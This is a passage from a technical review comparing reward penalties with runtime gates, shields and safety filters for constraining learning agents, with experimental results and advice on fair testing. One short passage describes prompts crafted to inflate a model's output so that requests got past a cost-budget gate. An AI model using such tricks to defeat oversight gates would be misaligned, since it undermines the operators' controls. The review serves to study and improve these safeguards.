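If every available action carries some risk, a shield that allows only zero-risk actions blocks them all. The designer then has to choose a risk threshold, which is the kind of numerical choice the shield was meant to avoid. But the threshold does not rise with the reward, whereas an agent with a fixed penalty accepts more risk when the reward is larger.

Small risks can still add up over a run. Pranger and Könighofer's formula assumes the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action, but the shield lets it take another small risk at the next step. Limiting the total risk over a run again requires a risk budget.

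Pranger and Könighofer can also treat random events as an opponent's moves, so that the shield permits only actions that stay safe whatever happens. This works if the possible disturbances have a limit, but the designer has to choose that limit. If the designer assumes that a car can always brake at 8 metres per second squared, the shield allows a 20-metre gap to an obstacle at 15 metres per second, because the car needs only about 14 metres to stop. On a wet road where the car brakes at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 22.5 metres and hits the obstacle.

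Proofs about a simplified model have the same weakness. Haroon and colleagues prove that their backup controller moves the system towards balance in a linear approximation of the physics. The proof's numerical condition holds for three of their four simulated machines but fails for the most complex drone, for which they have only test results.

Some rules have no reliable test. A gate can compare a quoted price with the price list, but it cannot reliably detect when a true statement misleads a customer by omission. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that software can check from the current records and the proposed call, which excludes rules that need legal interpretation or human judgement.

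A language model can help apply such rules, but with less certainty. *ActGov* (2026) uses a model only to extract facts about a call, such as where an argument came from, and uses fixed conditions to make the decision. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines fixed checks with a model that estimates the probability that an action complies, and blocks the action if the probability is too low. Both methods can fail if the model misreads the situation. The designer can enforce the testable part of the rule, such as "quote only prices from the list", and send doubtful cases to a person.

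### Training with the gate

A policy trained without a gate may work badly once the gate is in place. Without a gate or a penalty, the purchasing agent learns to order the €60,000 of equipment immediately. If the company then adds a gate that rejects unapproved orders, the agent keeps proposing the same order and earns nothing. If the gate is present during training, ordering immediately is worth 0, so the agent learns to ask for approval first.

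Robots have a similar problem, called *chattering*. The policy steers the robot towards a forbidden state, the filter steers it away, and the robot jerks back and forth. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found that a small drone followed its path poorly when they added a filter only after training. *FAITH* (2026), which learns a filter along with the policy, also reports lower returns when the policy does not train through the filter.

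Oh and colleagues prove that an agent can train with a gate and lose nothing compared with the best safe policy. The gate must block every action that might lead out of the viable states and leave all others unchanged. The argument has three steps:

1. Whatever the agent proposes, the gate carries out a permitted action. Every policy combined with the gate is therefore a safe policy.
2. The gate does not change permitted actions, so the agent can still follow any safe policy, including the best one.
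3. The highest return with the gate therefore equals the highest return of any safe policy.

The result also holds when training is imperfect: if the learned policy falls short of the best return by κ, the agent still never violates the constraint. With a penalty, the same shortfall can come from violating the constraint. A gate that is stricter than necessary keeps the agent safe but may rule out the best safe policy. The agent needs the same gate after training.

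Training under a gate also prevents violations while the agent learns, if each run starts in a viable state. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues draw a random starting state, check whether the filter can find a safe way to continue from it, and draw again if it cannot.

An agent trained with a shield, which blocks unsafe actions, may come to depend on it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested agents with their shields removed. Agents trained with a shield but without feedback about unsafe actions committed more violations than agents trained with no shield, because the shield had prevented the consequences they could have learned from.

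### Penalties on blocked attempts

When a gate replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one, proposing either has the same result, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing the forbidden action. In the heating example, proposals of 80% and 100% both become 75% and earn the same reward. The agent cannot tell from the reward which proposal was closer to the permitted range. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing* and explain that it can slow learning.

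A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use

reward − α‖proposed action − executed action‖²

With a perfect gate, any α above zero makes the optimal policy stop proposing forbidden actions, because the agent could propose the corrected action itself, get the same result and avoid the penalty. The value of α still affects how quickly the agent learns. When actions are discrete, a fixed penalty for each blocked action has the same effect. Haroon and colleagues subtract 100 from the reward whenever their backup controller takes over.

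An imperfect gate needs a larger penalty. Suppose the gate misses a share m of forbidden actions, a successful violation gains g over the permitted alternative, and the agent pays P for each blocked attempt. If it can still choose the permitted alternative after a block without losing anything, an attempt changes its expected return by

mg − (1 − m)P

The agent therefore has no reason to try if P is above mg/(1 − m). For the €60,000 order, g is 8.7. With a gate that misses 1% of violations, any penalty above 0.088 is enough, compared with 8.7 without a gate. The threshold is the same for an agent that would keep trying until it succeeded. It would be blocked 99 times on average before succeeding, and 99 penalties of 0.088 add up to about 8.7, the gain from the violation.

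As with any monitor, violations that the gate never catches, such as split orders, go unpunished, so the designer still needs an independent audit.

Keeping a penalty makes sense if the gate can miss violations, if blocks cause delay or use up managers' time, or if the agent may later work where the gate does not cover all its actions. With masking, the agent never attempts a forbidden action, so there is nothing to penalise. The designer should also leave out the penalty for gates that often block permitted actions. In the airline tests, penalising every block by the baggage gate would have punished the correct action in 40 of 42 cases.

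## Testing penalties against runtime enforcement

Few experiments have tested a penalty and a runtime check on the same task. The check allowed fewer violations in most of them, but the penalty often had a disadvantage, such as an untuned weight or a budget the agent could not observe.

### A planner that needs no training

Chen and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because part of their study involved no learning. They controlled heating and cooling in simulated commercial buildings with a planner that picks new settings every five minutes, using a model to predict each room's next temperature. One version of the planner considers only settings that should keep every room within its comfort band. The other considers all settings but adds a penalty for each degree outside the band. Both use the same model and solver.

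The scores below combine discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, and lower is better:

| Treatment of the limit | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

A large enough penalty gave the same result as the hard limit, as the theory of exact penalties predicts, but how large it had to be depended on the building. A weight of 10,000 worked best on the training scenarios, yet in the unseen buildings it scored 3.9% worse than the hard limit, which has no weight to tune. In Phoenix it scored 11.6% worse, while in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore the two performed equally well.

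A designer could use a penalty of 100,000 everywhere. This does no harm here because the planner solves each problem directly, but very large penalties can slow or destabilise training.

Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with a smaller weight on discomfort. Once that weight fell below about a quarter of its original value, the best penalty beat the hard limit by up to 28%. At those weights, the comfort band was a soft constraint, and the savings from leaving it outweighed the discomfort.

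### Agents that have to learn the limit

In the same simulator, Chen and colleagues trained three agents with identical networks. One had a fixed penalty, one had a Lagrange multiplier, and one had a projection that moved each action to the nearest setting predicted to keep the room comfortable. All three received the same predictions from the temperature model, so the projection had no advantage in what the agent could observe. The table gives losses per step in thousandths, and the total includes discomfort:

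| Method | Total loss, 50,000 steps | Total loss, 1.2 million steps | Total loss, 3 million steps | Discomfort, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 92.3 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 21.2 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 93.2 | 37.8 | 28.0 | 1.6 |
| Projection | 61.4 | 40.0 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

The multiplier ended with the lowest total loss. The projection was better for a designer who cares mainly about the limit, because it kept discomfort near 0.13 from the start, about a twelfth of the multiplier's final level. The projection's energy use and emissions got worse after about 1.3 million steps, and Chen and colleagues could not identify why. They suggest that training may have credited the agent's proposed action with the result of the corrected action.

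With the fixed penalty, the agent never learned to keep rooms within the comfort band, although the penalty's weight was 3.9 times the break-even value that Chen and colleagues estimated with the planner. They suspect that the training signal was too weak, because all rooms shared one reward, which made it hard to trace a loss to a particular room. The multiplier grew from 1 to between 19 and 30 in the first 400,000 steps, which made the signal from violations much stronger. But they tried only one fixed weight, so the experiment cannot rule out that a fixed penalty 20 or 30 times as large would have worked as well as the multiplier.

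Only two training runs per method went beyond 400,000 steps. The learning method also mattered more than the treatment of the limit. On a separate set of hidden test buildings, the best learned policy scored 0.0354, while the planner scored about 0.0118 with either a penalty or a hard limit.

Haroon and colleagues found a much larger gap in favour of enforcement. Their agents balanced simulated machines while acting as rarely as possible, so each agent chose both a control input and how long to hold it. Holding an input for longer saves communication but gives the machine more time to tip over. For one agent, a backup controller took over whenever the predicted tilt passed a threshold. For the other, the same prediction triggered a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, and nothing blocked the action. The table shows averages over three training runs. The intervals come from the best version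 of each agent saved during training:

| Machine | Steps over the threshold with the multiplier, best version | The same, final version | Mean interval, multiplier | Mean interval, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8% | 43% | 0.304 s | 0.385 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0% | 0.3% | 0.149 s | 0.308 s |
| Drone moving in a plane | 35% | 59% | 0.188 s | 0.281 s |

Haroon and colleagues report zero violations for the override on all three machines. The agent with the override also acted less often, so it did better on both measures.

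However, the multiplier was supposed to hold violations to 1% and its rate was 35%, so the experiment compares an override with a multiplier that failed to train properly. Haroon and colleagues also trained the multiplier with the reward for long intervals that had suited the override, without tuning it separately. And the agent with the override received a penalty of 100 each time the backup took over, so its results reflect both enforcement and a penalty.

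In the drone test, a violation meant a tilt of more than 9.6°, the point where the backup would have taken over. A run ended only at 30°, so the violation figures are not crash rates. For the pole on a cart, the violation threshold was 12°, which also ended the run. Each run could therefore contain at most one violating step, and even frequent failures could produce a low violation rate. Many runs of the final version ended early, yet violations made up only 0.3% of steps.

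On a more complex drone that moves in three dimensions, the multiplier had no violations either. Its mean interval was about 0.31 seconds, compared with 0.302 seconds with the override. For this drone, Haroon and colleagues switched to a different learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, and credit its entropy bonus with keeping the policy away from the limit. This was a single training run, and the override never activated. Still, the result suggests that the 35% on the simpler drone came partly from the learning algorithm.

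### Budgets the agent cannot see

*Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) applied the SARC design to the cost of running AI agents. One experiment compared a penalty with a gate on a stream of actions with random costs under a fixed total budget. Under the penalty, the agent took an action if its value exceeded λ times its cost. The gate admitted actions in order of arrival, as long as a cautious forecast of the next action's cost fitted within the remaining budget.

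With a small λ, the agent spent 1.7 times the budget. Besanson then chose λ so that average spending would match the budget, and 91.5% of runs still went over. With the gate, no run exceeded the budget, and the agent used 99.9% of it.

The penalty could hardly have outperformed runtime enforcement, because its rule did not depend on how much money was left. An agent that applies the same threshold to its first and last purchase cannot cut its spending after an expensive start. As in the earlier example of the monthly repair bill, the agent needs the remaining budget in its state.

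The 91.5% figure is also surprisingly high. If spending varied symmetrically around the budget, about half the runs would exceed it. For 91.5% of runs to exceed it in a bell-shaped distribution, the average would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations above the budget. The penalty may therefore have been too small to meet its stated target, unless a few runs with very low spending pulled the average down.

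Even a penalty that ignores the remaining budget can do better if the designer leaves a margin. If spending has a standard deviation of 3% of the budget and the designer aims for an average 7% below the budget, only about 1% of runs go over. The agent then leaves an average of 7% of its budget unspent, compared with 0.1% under the gate. The gate still has a real advantage, but a far smaller one than the difference between 91.5% and zero.

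Mguni, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, ran a similar comparison on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The agent could give insulin up to 40 times a day. In one version, masking removed the option to give insulin once the budget was used up. The other version had no fixed budget and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each unit of budget that a dose would have used.

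| Result per day | Masking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin doses | 40.0 | 82.6 |
| Time with blood sugar in the target range | 91.0% | 96.7% |
| Return | −28.27 | −28.99 |

The agent with the penalty controlled blood sugar better, but it used more than twice as many doses and its return was slightly lower. Blood sugar never fell below the target range in either version.

This comparison was also unequal. When Mguni and colleagues removed the hard limit, they also removed the remaining budget from the agent's observations. They penalized every dose of the day, not just those after the fortieth, and tested only one penalty weight. A fairer test would raise the weight until the agent averaged 40 doses a day, then compare time in range. The result also comes from one training run, one virtual patient and five test days.

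In the same study, Mguni and colleagues found that a penalty can do harm when a hard budget is already in place. They trained agents on a stock-control task with an ordering budget that the agents could not exceed. Adding a Lagrange multiplier on the orders each agent proposed lowered the average return from −294 to −1,874 and the share of demand met from stock from 98.6% to 61.5%. Results varied widely over the five training runs, but on average the multiplier made the agent order too little.

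In the diabetes task, the agent with a multiplier kept blood sugar in range only 11% of the time, compared with 91% for the main method. The multiplier seems to explain little of this gap, since the same learning algorithm without one reached only 12.6%. That algorithm made 100 policy updates during training, while the main method made about 195,000 gradient updates. Mguni and colleagues draw the same conclusion and do not count this result against constrained learning.

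### Zero violations by construction

If a test counts violations with the same rule the gate uses, and the gate applies the rule perfectly, the count has to be zero. This result confirms that the software works as intended, but provides no evidence about whether the rule is right or how often a real gate would fail.

Haroon and colleagues say their override produces zero violations "by construction". Their proof doesn't establish this, because the backup reduces a combined measure of tilt, speed and position, which can fall while the tilt briefly grows. The tilt during these runs therefore still needs to be measured.

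In Besanson's purchasing simulation, with 50 runs of 1,000 orders each, SARC let through no unapproved orders above €50,000 when its rules were exact. A simple if/else rule before the payment tool and a general-purpose policy engine also let none through. A filter on the agent's text output let through 19.4 forbidden orders per run, compared with 26.8 when checks came only after the purchase. SARC's zero is therefore little evidence for its particular design, because any exact check that acts before the order goes out would have had the same result.

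The simulation had no agent with a reward penalty, so it cannot show that a gate beats one. But the distribution of order sizes makes it possible to estimate what a penalty would have done. Suppose the agent earns the value of each order it places and nothing for an order it gives up. It then breaks the rule only when an order is worth more than the penalty:

| Penalty | Violations per 1,000 orders |
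|---|---|
| €100,000 | 6.0 |
| €200,000 | 1.0 |
| €500,000 | 0.06 |

A gate that missed 5% of violations let through 1.32 per 1,000. On this estimate, a penalty of €200,000 would do slightly better than that gate, provided a monitor caught every violation and training found the optimal policy. A perfect gate would still beat any finite penalty, because the simulation has no upper limit on order size.

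The remaining violations depend both on faults in the gate and on how often the agent could break the rule. Besanson concludes from the simulated errors that only the faults matter, but with ten times as many forbidden orders, a gate that misses 5% would let through about 13 per 1,000.

A gate can also have zero violations in ordinary use but fail when someone tries to defeat it. In *Green SARC*, Besanson wrote prompts that made a simulated model produce eight times as much text as usual. The gate admitted every prompt, and the real cost averaged 3.8 times the upper bound the gate had relied on. Requests that declared a cheap model but ran on an expensive one cost five times the bound.

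A gate can also prevent useful work, so counting violations gives only part of the result. Besanson replayed 50,000 real requests to language models with a budget of half their normal token use. The gate never went over budget, but it admitted only 36% of the requests, and 14% of the request sequences finished.

### The Safety Gym result

*Safe Value Functions* cites results from an older benchmark, Safety Gym, in which simulated robots must complete navigation tasks while avoiding hazards. Penalty methods with a Lagrange multiplier did better there than Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm designed to keep the expected cost within a limit at every policy update.

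This result has little bearing on runtime enforcement because CPO does not block actions. It relies on estimates of how each update will change the cost, and those estimates can be wrong. Both methods aim to keep average cost within a limit, so either can succeed while individual runs exceed that limit.

Neither CPO nor the multiplier consistently does better in later comparisons. In the stock-control task of Mguni and colleagues, CPO had a higher average return, at −1,323 against −1,874, but both did far worse than an agent with only the hard budget. In the diabetes task, the two did about equally poorly. Belouadah and colleagues tested twelve algorithms and found that penalty methods also differ widely from one another.

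Moghimi and Ávila Pires's agent earned the highest returns in their tests on similar navigation tasks, but it went over budget in 9% of the car's runs. Better training methods have reduced violations without eliminating them, so there is still a reason to add a runtime check when the limit has to hold in every run.

### How to run a fair test

A company that wants to choose between a penalty and a gate for its purchasing agent can avoid most of these problems with a careful design:

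1. Train four versions of the agent: with neither method, with the penalty, with the gate, and with both. The fourth version shows whether a penalty on blocked attempts helps or makes the agent too cautious.
2. Use the same learning algorithm, number of updates and observations for all four. If the gate can read the remaining budget and the approval records, the agent with the penalty should see them too.
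3. Tune the penalty. The designer can start from the calculated break-even value, try several multiples of it, and include a Lagrange multiplier if the limit allows some violations. The test should use environments that played no part in the tuning.
4. Give the gate realistic faults, such as outdated approval records, split orders and wrong cost forecasts.
5. Count violations with an independent record, such as the bank's list of payments, and apply one definition to every version.

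Violations need to be defined carefully. In the diabetes study, one agent gave 43.4 doses a day under a hard budget of 40 without a recorded violation, because the budget and the dose count measured slightly different things.

As well as averages, the test report should give the share of runs with at least one violation, the size of the violations and the amount of useful work. If one agent overspends by €1,000 in every run and another by €100,000 in one run out of 100, their average overspending is the same, but the first needs a slightly smaller budget and the second needs protection against a rare, expensive failure.

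### How many runs are enough

If no violation occurs in n independent runs, the *rule of three* puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the chance of a violation per run, with 95% confidence. Let p be the true chance. The probability of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a violation | Upper limit on the chance per run |
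|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a penalty leaves a 1-in-2,000 chance of a violation per run, a test with 100 runs will show no violations about 95% of the time, and the penalty will look as safe as a perfect gate. The designer needs about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The runs have to be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand runs with the same supplier and order reveal little about other suppliers and cannot show how the agent would behave if someone tried to deceive it.

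Repeated tests of one trained agent do not show how reliable the training is. Suppose a designer trains three agents and tests each one 1,000 times without a violation. Each agent's chance of a violation is then below about 0.3% per test, with 95% confidence. But the designer has seen only three results of the training itself. Even if 63% of training runs produced an unsafe agent, three safe ones in a row would occur about 5% of the time. A company that retrains its agent every month therefore has to test each new version, or train many more agents before relying on the method.

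The length of a run also matters. If each run covers one day of purchasing, an upper limit of 0.1% on the chance of a violation per run still allows a 31% chance of at least one violation in a year.
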